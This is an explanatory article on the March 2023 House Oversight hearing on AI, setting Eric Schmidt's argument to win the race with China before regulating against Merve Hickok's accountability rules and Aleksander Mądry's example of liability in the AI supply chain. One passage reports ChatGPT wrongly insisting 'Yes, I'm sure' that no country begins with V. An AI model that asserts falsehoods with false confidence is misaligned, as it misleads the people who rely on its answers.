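# The March 2023 House Oversight hearing "Advances in AI": Eric Schmidt and Merve Hickok on regulation

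## What happened at the hearing

A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on artificial intelligence, "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?", in Washington on 8 March 2023. Four witnesses testified, and two of them disagreed sharply about regulation. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that the United States had to win a race with China and could correct misuse of the technology afterwards. Merve Hickok, who chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, argued that the country lacked the laws it needed and should hold AI companies accountable from the design stage onwards.

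The hearing took place about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video) familiar to the public. Congress had passed no general law on AI, but it had passed some laws on the government's own use of it, including safeguards for buying AI systems and training for the officials who buy them. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, mentioned these laws at 10 o'clock that morning while chairing the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, told her witnesses that afternoon that the senators "beat us by four hours".

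### The subcommittee and its witnesses

This was the first hearing of Mace's panel, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, which was about five weeks old. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that James Comer, chair of the full Oversight Committee, had announced on 31 January that he would split an older subcommittee in two.

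Under the House Oversight Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2023), Mace's subcommittee dealt with information security and privacy, the federal government's own information technology, and federal purchasing. It could hold hearings, take testimony, amend bills that the full committee referred to it, and report back to that committee. According to the House Oversight Democrats' *Committee Jurisdiction*, the full committee may investigate "any matter", including matters that belong to other committees, but its bills mostly concern the running of government, including the civil service, procurement, public records and the post. According to an older House manual, precedent generally bars a committee from reporting a bill on a subject that the House has not referred to it. Mace's members could therefore ask whatever they liked about private AI companies, but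 a general law to govern those companies would probably have had to start in another committee. The subcommittee considered no bill on 8 March and took no vote.

House rules also let the minority party call witnesses of its own choosing on at least one day of any hearing. The minority seldom has to use this rule because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), the two sides usually negotiate and the majority then invites the minority's witnesses. Republicans controlled the House in 2023, and Hickok testified at the Democrats' invitation. She is the only person labeled "Minority Witness" in the witness list on the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) web page.

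The House hearing avoided the kind of partisan dispute over witnesses that arose in the Senate that morning. Mace and Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, opened by complimenting each other and promising to "make music together". In the Democratic-controlled Senate, Republicans wanted the psychologist and author Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters insisted that every witness appear in person and sit for a staff interview first, and Senator Ron Johnson replied that no Republicans would attend.

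Schmidt appeared as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit he founded in 2021 to work on AI and American competitiveness. He had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up and which delivered its final report in March 2021. Aleksander Mądry was a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and directed its Center for Deployable Machine Learning. Scott Crowder was a vice president at IBM Quantum. Hickok had managed recruitment technology internationally at Bank of America Merrill Lynch before moving into AI policy. Her group, CAIDP, trains policy specialists and publishes an index of AI policies and practices in 75 countries.

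### Two statements by ChatGPT

Mace opened the session at 2:19 p.m. with a statement on the promise and dangers of generative models. She read that AI could cut the government's costs and improve its decisions, but could also automate jobs, invade privacy and deepen inequality. Before giving the floor to Connolly, she revealed that ChatGPT had written the statement. In the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), she credits the program with "every single word" up to that point. This was slightly inaccurate, because she had added a few phrases to the prepared text as she read.

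One line of the text called for "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable" for what their AI systems do. Hickok asked for something similar later in the afternoon, whereas Schmidt advised letting American companies and scientists build the technology and leaving the government to deal with misuse.

The line is weak evidence of Mace's own opinion, since ChatGPT wrote it. Even so, the House Oversight Committee's press release from that day, *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023), credits her with highlighting the need for such a framework. In her own first question, Mace asked how to make AI safe and beneficial "without stifling innovation". Her subcommittee took up AI again on 17 September 2025, in the hearing printed as the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). The committee's press release for that day, *Mace Opens Hearing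 on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says she emphasised the need to keep growing AI so that the country stays dominant in a global technology race, a position closer to Schmidt's.

Mace also said she believed her opening statement was the first at a hearing to be written by ChatGPT or any other AI model. She acknowledged that Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already read an AI-written speech on the House floor. He did so on 25 January, six weeks earlier, in support of a bill to create a joint US-Israel AI center. *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story that his office republished, describes how he asked for 100 words and had to refine the prompt several times before he got a text he could use. His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech read in Congress.

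Like Mace, Schmidt asked ChatGPT to write a congressional opening statement, specifying 1,000 words in his own voice. He included the result in italics as a second statement in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2023), but did not read it aloud. He labelled it ("I did not draft the italicized statement below") and called it mostly, though not perfectly, accurate. Anyone quoting the document has to distinguish the two statements, because the italic text takes up about half of it and recommends that generative AI "be subject to appropriate regulation and oversight". In the pages he wrote himself, Schmidt makes no general request of that kind. He proposes narrower duties for online platforms, such as knowing where content comes from and who the users are.

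The two machine-written texts are very similar. Both contain praise for the technology, a list of its risks, and calls for transparency, accountability and cooperation between government and industry. Since one was presented under the name of a Republican politician and the other imitated a former Google executive, the similarity probably reflects how ChatGPT tends to write more than the opinions of either person.

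### Testimony and questions

The witnesses took an oath and had five minutes each. Schmidt spoke first and argued for beating China in AI. Mądry then warned about the "AI supply chain", his term for the layers of companies and models between a large AI model and the products people use. Hickok spoke last and answered no to the question in the hearing's full title, "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?"

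Crowder, who spoke third, gave most of his time to quantum computing. He said ordinary computers will never be good at a certain class of problems, however big the machines get, and quantum computers could take on some of these in combination with AI. His main example was fraud detection, where a quantum algorithm's different method of finding patterns in data might catch more real fraud and raise fewer false alarms. IBM had machines with more than 400 qubits (quantum bits) and expected to reach 4,000 by the middle of the decade. Under questioning, Crowder conceded that nobody had yet shown a practical use in which a quantum computer beat an ordinary one. He asked Congress to renew the National Quantum Initiative, a federal research programme from 2018, and increase its funding, contrasting American spending with the $15 billion that China planned to invest. (The transcript gives the programme's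 original budget as $1.7 billion, while *Opening Statement* (Crowder, 2023) gives it as $1.27 billion.) On AI itself, he recommended that companies voluntarily appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had done. He added that countries would need "an appropriate regulatory environment" but did not say what it should contain.

Ten of the 13 members present then asked questions. Under the committee's rules, each member gets five minutes, and questioning alternates between the parties where practicable. Members choose which witness to question, so a witness has little chance to respond to another witness unless someone invites a response.

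| Member | Main subjects | Witnesses who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mace (R) | Safety and innovation, computer chips, catastrophic risk | Schmidt, Mądry |
| Connolly (D) | Congress's reluctance to regulate technology, China | Mądry, Schmidt |
| Timmons (R) | Jobs | Crowder, Schmidt |
| Lynch (D) | Progress since the NSCAI report, technical training | Schmidt, Mądry, Hickok |
| Burchett (R) | China, cyberattacks, privacy, encryption | Schmidt, Mądry, Crowder |
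| Mfume (D) | The AI supply chain, faulty algorithms | Mądry, Schmidt |
| Burlison (R) | Who can get hold of AI, quantum hardware | Schmidt, Crowder |
| Gomez (D) | Racial bias, civil liberties | Hickok |
| Greene (R) | Military AI, Chinese theft of technology | Schmidt |
| Khanna (D) | Military adoption of technology, Silicon Valley, Europe | Schmidt, Mądry |

Schmidt answered in nine of the ten turns, Mądry in six, Crowder in three and Hickok in two. Eight members put questions to Schmidt by name, and he also answered one that Kweisi Mfume had put to the whole panel. Hickok was able to give her first answer because Tim Burchett, the Republican next in line, suggested that Mace let Stephen Lynch continue past his five minutes. The subject by then was education and training, so Hickok talked about public research facilities and about teaching lawyers and sociologists how AI works. Only Jimmy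 Gomez asked her about the subject she had come to discuss. He asked what Congress could do about racial bias in AI systems and whether it was too late for guardrails, a term used loosely at the hearing for any limits, from voluntary practice to binding law. In her final answer, Hickok said it was "not at all" too late.

No Republican asked Hickok a question. Party explains only part of this, because three of the five Democrats who asked questions didn't ask her any either, and four of the five got answers from Schmidt. He was the best-known witness and had testified about his commission's report before, at a hearing that Lynch chaired. According to the House Oversight Committee's list of written questions sent after the session, Connolly wrote to all four witnesses, and Mace wrote to everyone except Hickok.

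Schmidt and Hickok never addressed each other during the hearing. The closest they came to a clash was at the very end, when Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained about Europeans lecturing Americans on technology. Schmidt gave what he called a "cynical answer", that Europe would lead in regulation and therefore in nothing else. Hickok did not get another turn to speak, but Connolly took up the point in his closing remarks. He said Schmidt might be right about the Europeans, but Hickok and Mądry had shown a need for "some Federal intervention", and Congress might learn from Europe's rules what to do or what to avoid.

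### The accounts afterwards

The published summaries could leave readers with quite different ideas of what had happened. The Republican majority published its version, the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), the day after the hearing. It quotes Schmidt on Chinese values, Crowder on quantum computing, and Mądry on how easy the new tools are to use, but it omits the risks Mądry went on to list. It does not mention Hickok. It presents Mace, the chair, as wanting to keep "government red tape" from holding up progress. The day before, the same committee had said she wanted a clear legal framework for companies.

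CAIDP, by contrast, quotes Hickok at length and no other witness on its page about the hearing, and says that members of Congress "appeared to share her assessment". As evidence, it cites closing remarks by Connolly and Mace. Connolly's remark supports the claim, since he said outright that there had to be guidelines. Mace's is weaker support because she agreed that the country was not ready for what was coming, which is half of Hickok's position, but did not call for legislation in closing.

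Press coverage emphasized calls for regulation. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* led with Mądry and reported that a panel of experts wanted Congress to act now. It attributed the line about a legal framework to Mace "via ChatGPT", which was about as accurate as any outlet's attribution. Broadband Breakfast's *Oversight Committee Members Concerned About New AI, As Witnesses Propose Some Solutions* (2023) also reported that the experts called for more government regulation. MeriTalk went further and wrote that the witnesses "unanimously agreed" on the need for guardrails before AI came into widespread use. The transcript does not support this, because Schmidt wanted the country to build first and none of Crowder's recommendations required guardrails before widespread use.

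Mfume had said that the testimony "scared the hell out of me". In closing, Mace told him she hoped this would be the first of a series of hearings. She also predicted that AI would be programming AI within five years, if it was not already.

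## Eric Schmidt's case: win the race, then correct misuse

In the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Schmidt gives part of his argument in his opening statement and the rest in answers to Mace, Connolly and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Together, his remarks make the case that the United States should first secure a lead over China in AI, because whoever leads will shape the technology.

1. AI will change how people think and work. Schmidt expected machines to generate much of what people read and watch within a few years, and he compared the arrival of "nonhuman intelligences" to the start of the age of reason.
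2. AI carries the values of the people who build it. Schmidt asked members to picture the technology behind teaching and entertainment "imbued with Chinese values, not American values".
3. China intends to lead and is capable of it. It had announced that it would be the dominant force in AI by 2030, and Schmidt told Mace that the United States was "not that far ahead".
4. American law reaches only American developers. When engineers build a system in China, Schmidt told Greene, "you can't pass a law to change that".
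5. The United States should therefore build first. American scientists and companies would "get something pretty close to what we want", and Congress could then "work on the edges where you have misuse".

Schmidt supported the claim about China by telling Connolly that four or five American or British companies had very large language models (systems that learn to predict text, like the one behind ChatGPT). The Chinese company Baidu had at least one too, and the largest one not owned by a company belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He called the situation a "national emergency" because the technology could speed up science, help someone design dangerous viruses, or let an army make decisions faster than its enemy.

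Schmidt said much less to support the claim about values, though his argument depends on it. He didn't explain how a builder's values get into a model, or whether they survive once other people adapt it. His only evidence was that American technology companies had been good "exports of our values" for 30 or 40 years. When Mace turned to Mądry a few minutes later, Mądry used social media, which American companies largely built, as his example of AI that was neither transparent nor aligned with society's goals. If Mądry was right, building a technology in America doesn't ensure that it comes close to what Americans want.

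It is also unclear how much leading matters. The economist Jason Furman thinks that being first will probably count only in some areas, and that the risk of AI going rogue is one that countries share, according to Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*

### What Schmidt wanted from Congress

Most of Schmidt's requests were for money and people. He wanted the government to keep paying for basic research, and he reminded Khanna that federal money for early researchers had created the industry. He also backed a shared national computing resource for AI research. He said that a large model cost $100 million to $200 million to build and that university researchers like Mądry had no access to such systems.

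Schmidt asked Congress to let in highly skilled foreigners. But Stanford's 2026 report on AI, as described by Fortune (2026), found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, although more were still arriving than leaving.

Schmidt mostly praised existing policy on computer chips. He credited Congress for the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and said Taiwan's TSMC and Korea's Samsung were now putting plants in the United States. He praised the Trump and Biden administrations for restricting China's access to advanced hardware. He also wanted to work with other democracies so that "the West can do this together".

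Schmidt's most detailed request concerned the government's own staff and came from the NSCAI, the commission he had chaired. Lynch recalled that its report had about 800 pages and 16 major recommendations, and asked what had become of them. Schmidt estimated that Congress had adopted about half, through the annual defence bill and other routes. He said it had helped that the commission wrote the legislative text itself.

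Schmidt thought the largest omission was a civilian academy for digital skills. Students would get technical training and repay it by working for the government, much as cadets do at the military academies. He suggested that states or leading universities could run the programme. When Khanna asked about a service academy for technology, Schmidt was less keen. He said the armed forces already had very good people, but their promotion rules put brilliant people on guard duty. He thought changing those rules would do more good. He also complained that the military bought software on a 15-year cycle, as if it were hardware.

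### Three rules for platforms

Schmidt did propose three regulations in his written testimony. He repeated them in his opening statement, with differences that affect what they would cover.

| Rule | Written testimony | Opening statement |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of content | Platforms must be able to establish where content on them came from | Platforms must know where content came from and be able to tell people |
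| Identity of users | Someone must know who is behind each personal or company profile | Platforms must have some notion of who users are, even if they don't tell other users |
| Algorithms | A site must publish its algorithms "for promoting and choosing content" and answer for them | "These systems" must publish how their algorithms work, and someone must hold them to it |

The written rules apply to social media and similar sites. The third concerns the software that decides which posts people see. A company writes that software for a purpose and can describe it. The spoken version isn't limited to such sites, and because Schmidt had just been talking about language models, a listener could reasonably have thought it covered ChatGPT too.

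That broader rule would have been hard to obey. Near the end of the hearing, Schmidt told Khanna that "we still don't understand exactly how these algorithms work". Companies could publish their training methods and test results, but they couldn't fully explain how the algorithms work. He probably meant the narrower, written version.

The rules deal mainly with misinformation and foreign interference, and Schmidt justified them by citing "Russian actors" and attacks by other states. They don't require companies to test models before releasing them, and they would do little for someone wrongly denied a loan by an AI system.

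Schmidt made the race argument aloud at the hearing. His written testimony does not mention China, and competition comes up only in the description of SCSP's work and in the titles of some of the four publications he attached. In it, he warns that AI can worsen bias and inequality, and says that experts from many fields, "not just technologists", should make the decisions about AI.

### Can the correction come later?

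Schmidt's plan assumes that Congress can fix misuse after companies have built the technology. Some of his own answers make that doubtful.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, suggested that the cost of the equipment at least limited who could use AI. Schmidt disagreed. Training a model is very expensive, he said, but anyone can then copy the trained model to a laptop and run it. He expected terrorists to do so, since "all you need is a computer or a phone". Congress can order a company to change a service that runs on the company's own machines, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The useful time to check such models for dangerous abilities is therefore before release, and Schmidt's plan includes no check then.

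Schmidt described to Burchett a future war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops the war, all within one millisecond. He could not see how to build systems reliable enough to put in charge of a war that moves faster than people can make decisions. "I don't have a good solution for that," he said. An American lead wouldn't solve this problem, because the side that was ahead would still have to trust its machines. Schmidt later said that AI was not ready to make a final life-or-death decision and might never be.

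Schmidt also did not say when the United States would be far enough ahead to turn to misuse. He told Greene that the research ideas were public and international, so the United States could not keep China from getting them. He told Burchett that a secret effort like the Manhattan Project would fail for the same reason, and that the country would have to "win by staying ahead", which has no set end.

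His answer to Greene does contain a good reply to all this: a country can regulate an industry only if it has one. If the best AI companies were Chinese, Congress could not question their executives or change how they train their models. Even the laptop problem partly supports him, because a strict American rule on releasing models would not stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese one.

However, this reply applies much better to how companies build and release models than to how businesses use them. American law can reach a product that is sold or used in the United States, wherever its makers live, so it still covers an Ohio bank that uses a Chinese model to reject customers. The reply is also a reason to have an AI industry, but not a reason to leave that industry alone at first. To support that, Schmidt needed to show that early rules would make the country lose its lead, and at the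 hearing he offered only his quip about Europe.

### Schmidt's money in AI

Schmidt had a financial interest in the industry he was asking Congress to support. In 2021, two years before the hearing, he invested in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, when it was worth $461 million, according to *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026) reports that he put tens of millions of dollars into an early funding round and owns about 1% of the company. It also reports that by October 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, investors thought it could be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% stake would be worth $18 billion to $20 billion.

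Schmidt's written testimony refers to his "time in the private sector" but lists no current investments. At the hearing, he described himself only as "a person who is associated with a number of" technology companies. No member asked what he owned. Greene came closest when she read a headline saying Schmidt was building "the perfect AI war-fighting machine". He replied that this was "for the benefit of the United States", and they moved on to drones.

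CNBC had already reported in October 2022 that Schmidt invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the NSCAI, without disclosing this publicly, though it found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. When the size of his Anthropic stake came out in 2026, he and the company declined to comment, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة رئيس "جوجل" السابق في "أنثروبيك" قد ترفع ثروته* (2026).

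His business interests have grown since the hearing. In a 2026 talk at an SCSP event, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he said he had a company in Ukraine and had built several data-centre businesses.

As an investor in an American AI company, Schmidt stands to gain if Congress funds the field and regulates it late. That doesn't make his race argument wrong, and parts of it, such as China's public announcements, are easy to check independently. But his word alone should not count for much where he gave little evidence. The most important claim with little evidence behind it is that American companies, if left to build, will produce roughly what the public wants.

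### What Schmidt has said since

Later in March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in developing the most complex AI systems. In early April, Schmidt opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported, but he wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss "appropriate guardrails". This differed a little from what he had told Mace, because the discussion of limits would now start during the race.

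Schmidt changed his view of who was winning several times. He said in October 2023 that the United States led China, and in November 2024 that it was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). In an undated Bloomberg interview, which CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes, he said he had believed China was at least two years behind and was "now wrong". Then he told a Harvard forum that China might fall behind for lack of funding, as Chang reports in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. These changes make his estimates a poor measure of the gap, but they had little effect on his advice, which was to compete harder whether the country was ahead or behind.

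In 2023 Schmidt had presented winning the race as the way to be safe, but in March 2025 he made a new argument, which implies that coming close to winning is itself dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a country on the verge of a decisive lead in AI would tempt its rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. That June, in a keynote about a competitor only six months behind the United States, Schmidt warned that the race could destabilise relations between countries, according to Fortune (2025).

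He also became less sure that the best model wins. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, published in December 2025, Schmidt (2025) wrote that China was putting its effort into using AI widely. He cited a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. He concluded that America's greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". This weakens the link he had drawn in 2023 between inventing the technology and shaping it, since a country could invent it and leave another to shape it.

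By the SCSP talk in 2026, Schmidt thought China was within six months of the United States, down from the one to two years he had estimated a year earlier. He said the chip restrictions he had praised to Congress were working less well because Chinese engineers had found ways to build nearly as good a model on weaker hardware. He was most bothered that China's models were open, so anyone could download and alter them. The authorities know which company to call about a big American model, but a single malicious person could add dangerous abilities to an open one and nobody would be in control.

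This is the laptop problem he had described to Burlison, but now he concluded that governments and companies should agree on limits before the harm happened. He admitted that such a deal would be fragile, because any member developing a better system would be tempted to break it, and compared it to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel.

In October 2026 Schmidt reportedly went further, telling a San Francisco conference that the contest was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should cooperate through rational dialogue (China Daily, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型*, 2026). He also predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in such remarks, and it paraphrases them in a single paragraph, so his exact words may have been more guarded.

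## Merve Hickok's case for accountability rules, and Aleksander Mądry's complication

Schmidt wanted Congress to deal with misuse later, but Hickok thought the harm had already started. In her opening statement, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, she described hiring software that disadvantaged disabled applicants and health software that made inaccurate predictions for patients of colour. Lenders had offered women less credit, and police had arrested innocent people because of biased facial recognition. Most of these systems were older than ChatGPT and sorted and scored people instead of writing text.

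Hickok, who had experience in hiring, wrote in *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023) that she left the corporate world after seeing recruitment technology reject candidates for reasons unrelated to the job. She then found the same problem in loans, mortgage valuations and tenant screening.

Hickok gave most of her reasoning in her answer to Jimmy Gomez. He had just recalled a facial recognition test that matched about 28 members of Congress with people who had committed crimes, even though it used well-lit photographs from the members' websites. Hickok said that when a system like this turns someone down for credit, insurance or a job, nobody may be able to repeat the decision or trace its cause, which makes it hard to hold anyone liable. She wanted accountability rules, meaning legal duties that would let people check an AI system's decisions and trace them to someone who must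 answer for them.

She also expected organisations to connect their systems, so that one system's error would become another's input. She gave no example, but suppose a bank's software wrongly marks a woman as a bad credit risk. A landlord's software rejects her because of her credit rating, and an employer's software then marks her down for having no fixed address. The second and third systems work as intended, yet she misses out on a flat and a job because of the bank's mistake. Hickok offered no evidence of how often errors already spread this way, and her written testimony doesn't include the prediction.

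Hickok thought accountability would help the industry too, because people have to trust AI before they adopt it. She said presidents of both parties had agreed. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for the federal government's own use of AI, which had to be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a policy framework the Biden White House published in October 2022, called for safe and fair systems, privacy, and a human alternative to automated decisions. Joe Biden had also asked both parties for legislation to hold companies accountable for their algorithms.

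Hickok concluded that the rules had to apply "from the very start", when developers choose their data and design the system. She added in writing that it might be too late to act once harm appeared.

### What she said and what she only wrote

Most of Hickok's spoken requests were modest. She asked Congress to hold more hearings and to listen to people affected by AI. She wanted the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to move ahead with its overdue rules for federal agencies that use AI. She also wanted the government to employ experts from more fields. She wanted workers in general to understand AI better and research to spread beyond a few companies and universities. She urged Congress to pass legislation but did not describe it.

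In her written testimony, Hickok also told Congress to hear from technical experts who wanted an Algorithmic Safety Bureau to assess the risks of untested systems. She called a proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, for an agency to look into these issues "a good starting point". She didn't say what powers or budget either body should have.

Hickok also wrote in her testimony that the United States invests more than any other country in research and public procurement but does not demand accountable algorithms from those who receive the money. Congress could attach that condition to contracts without regulating the whole private market, and federal purchasing was part of the work of Mace's subcommittee. In her spoken testimony, Hickok touched on this idea only for research.

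Her most direct answer to the race argument also appears only in her written statement, which said the country was heading towards "a dangerous technology-fueled race" with a foreign adversary. At the hearing, she replaced this with a sentence about the United States losing its leadership in AI policy. The official transcript garbles the phrase as "AI post leadership", but the Center for AI and Digital Policy gives the right wording on its page about the hearing. Members may have read the original, since Mace said they had read the written statements.

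Hickok argued in writing that leadership was about more than the race with China. Europe was moving first on AI rules and would probably set them for the industry worldwide. China was trying to take the lead while also pursuing "an aggressive regulatory strategy". If China could regulate and compete at the same time, she argued, Schmidt needed to explain why the United States could not.

This is a good point, but Hickok didn't say what China's rules required. Rules about what a chatbot may write on politics, for instance, would not help a rejected loan applicant. She also had no reply to Schmidt's observation that American law cannot change how engineers build AI in China.

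### Goals without a draft

Hickok wanted companies to build systems that were accountable, transparent and replicable, but she did not draft a rule. To turn those goals into law, Congress would have to decide which systems to cover, how much a bank must explain to a rejected customer, and what happens to a bank that refuses. She did not estimate the cost of complying, or say whether a start-up should face the same duties as Google. Five minutes was too short for such detail, but she could have put it in her written testimony, or supplied draft text as Schmidt's commission had done.

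Her appeal to both presidents is also weaker than it sounds, because only Biden had asked to impose such standards on private companies. Trump's order covered only the government's own use of AI, so it shows that he accepted a list of good qualities for AI systems, but not that he wanted to require them of companies.

Hickok told the members that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI making important decisions about their lives. She cited a March 2022 Pew Research Center report, but in her footnote she quoted its finding that 45% of adults, the largest group, were equally concerned and excited. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited as 37%. That leaves at most 18% who were more excited, so concerned adults outnumbered excited ones by about two to one but were not a majority.

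Public opinion has since moved towards Hickok's description. Hickok and Rotenberg report from Pew's newer surveys that by June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, the share who were more concerned rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

However, these figures weaken her claim that adoption depends on trust. Concern grew while AI spread, and the weekly use among American workers in the poll Schmidt cited suggests that many people use a technology that worries them.

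Distrust may do more damage to the industry through politics. Voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures in 2026, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, and 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll opposed a new data centre in their community. Even this evidence is uncertain, because people can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without having a view on biased algorithms.

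### Mądry's hiring example

Mądry shared many of Hickok's worries, including bias and weak accountability. But his account of how companies build AI products makes it harder to tell whom her rules should hold liable.

The products start from a base model, a large and costly AI model that other companies build on. Mądry (2023), in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, expected only a few companies to make such models and a great many to build on them. More than 900 organisations were already using OpenAI's models, and in one week in February 2023 Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap announced plans to use them.

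Mądry gave the example of a company that wants AI to help it choose whom to hire. The company would probably combine a few hiring models from outside vendors rather than build the software itself. Those vendors might rely on tools from other vendors, such as one that summarises interviews and another that picks out key facts from résumés. A base model like GPT, which runs ChatGPT, might be at the start of this AI supply chain.

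Suppose the base model has a fault, perhaps from an error in data collection, that makes it rate graduates of one high school too low. Every hiring tool built on the model would probably inherit the fault. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another company, but these graduates would keep running into the same fault at different companies and might struggle to find any job.

Mądry then imagined that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, found the company's hiring policy discriminatory. He asked who should take the blame and fix the problem, and named four parties that might be responsible. Each could offer a plausible defence, though he did not spell these out.

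| Who might be liable | A plausible defence |
|---|---|
| The employer | It bought the tool and cannot see how it works |
| The seller of the hiring tool | The fault came from another company's model |
| Whoever assembled the tool's data | The data looked sound, and others decided how to use it |
| The developer of the base model | It built a general model, not one for hiring |

All four defences could be true. Mądry warned that a layered system might fail even if everyone involved had fulfilled their duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable precautions. The rejected graduates would then have been harmed even though no one was careless.

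Testing each layer separately would not solve this. Ordinary software works well in layers, but Mądry wrote that connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves in ways nobody can predict. The systems' data may also overlap in hidden ways, and even very large systems have no guaranteed level of performance.

Nor could the employer simply ask the software for its reasons. Some laws require decision-makers to explain a decision to the person it affects, and a human can at least be asked. A chatbot would produce a fluent explanation, but Mądry thought it would be a mistake to rely on one, since even experts did not know exactly why ChatGPT generated what it did. He gave an example of how convincing a wrong answer could be. ChatGPT's reply to a question about countries beginning with V was that there were none, and when the user asked it to confirm, it gave the same answer again with "Yes,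 I'm sure". (Vietnam and Venezuela are two.)

### Who should be liable?

Mądry's example shows that Hickok's "design stage" is several stages at different companies. The base model's developer can't foresee every product that others will build on it, and the employer took no part in designing any of the layers. Her demand for repeatable decisions would also be difficult to meet. If the developer updated the base model in May, the employer might be unable to reproduce a rejection from April unless someone had kept the old version.

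But Congress could hold the employer responsible for any discriminatory result without knowing which layer caused it, and leave the employer to recover its losses from its vendors. An auditor can sometimes prove discrimination without seeing inside the software, for example by submitting pairs of résumés identical except for the high school and comparing the scores.

But this would not repair the base model. Hundreds of employers could each pay compensation while the same fault kept affecting applicants elsewhere. To fix it, the law would also have to impose duties on companies further up the supply chain. Mądry raised this possibility himself when he asked whether each company should have to meet set specifications or communicate its design process. His example is therefore a better argument for drafting Hickok's rules carefully than for doing without them.

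Mądry wanted to go more slowly than Hickok. He told Connolly that regulation was a very important tool, but warned against rushing it and said that even rushed rules might not keep up with AI. He said the government should first ask companies what their algorithms were meant to achieve, how anyone would know whether they had achieved it, and how the public could influence those aims. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* describes this questioning as "a precursor to regulation". He also insisted that the government could not "abdicate AI to the big tech", because those companies had different priorities.

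Connolly doubted that Congress would act quickly, given its record on social media. Mądry said this worried him too, and that the conversations should therefore start now.

This order makes sense, since legislators who don't understand the hiring chain are likely to write a bad law for it. But Mądry did not say what should happen if a company gave evasive answers, or when rules should replace the questions. Neither his plan nor Schmidt's would help an applicant whom faulty software rejected in the meantime.

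### Mądry's move to OpenAI

Mądry made more specific proposals three months later in a second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested that the law could require labels on AI-generated content aimed at consumers. It could also require companies that offer powerful AI services to identify their clients and report suspicious activity to agencies such as the FBI, much as banks do under money-laundering laws. These measures targeted fraud and manipulation and would not settle who is liable for a discriminatory hiring tool.

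Mądry disclosed in a footnote to that statement that he had recently begun a leave from MIT and was spending it at OpenAI. He said he was testifying in a personal capacity. In March he had told Khanna that the country should not leave a strategically important technology to Silicon Valley. Schmidt teased him for "speaking as a professor at MIT", and Mądry replied that he liked Silicon Valley.

According to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of the company's models. OpenAI moved him to other work in 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the new work a "very important research project", according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, and Fortune (2025) describes the role as related to AI reasoning. Mądry resigned in May 2026. That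 October, La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

Mądry's later career is a reason to read his newer statements about AI companies with some care. But his March testimony hardly served OpenAI's interests, because he raised the possibility that the developer of a base model should be responsible for what other companies' products do.

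### Hickok's work since the hearing

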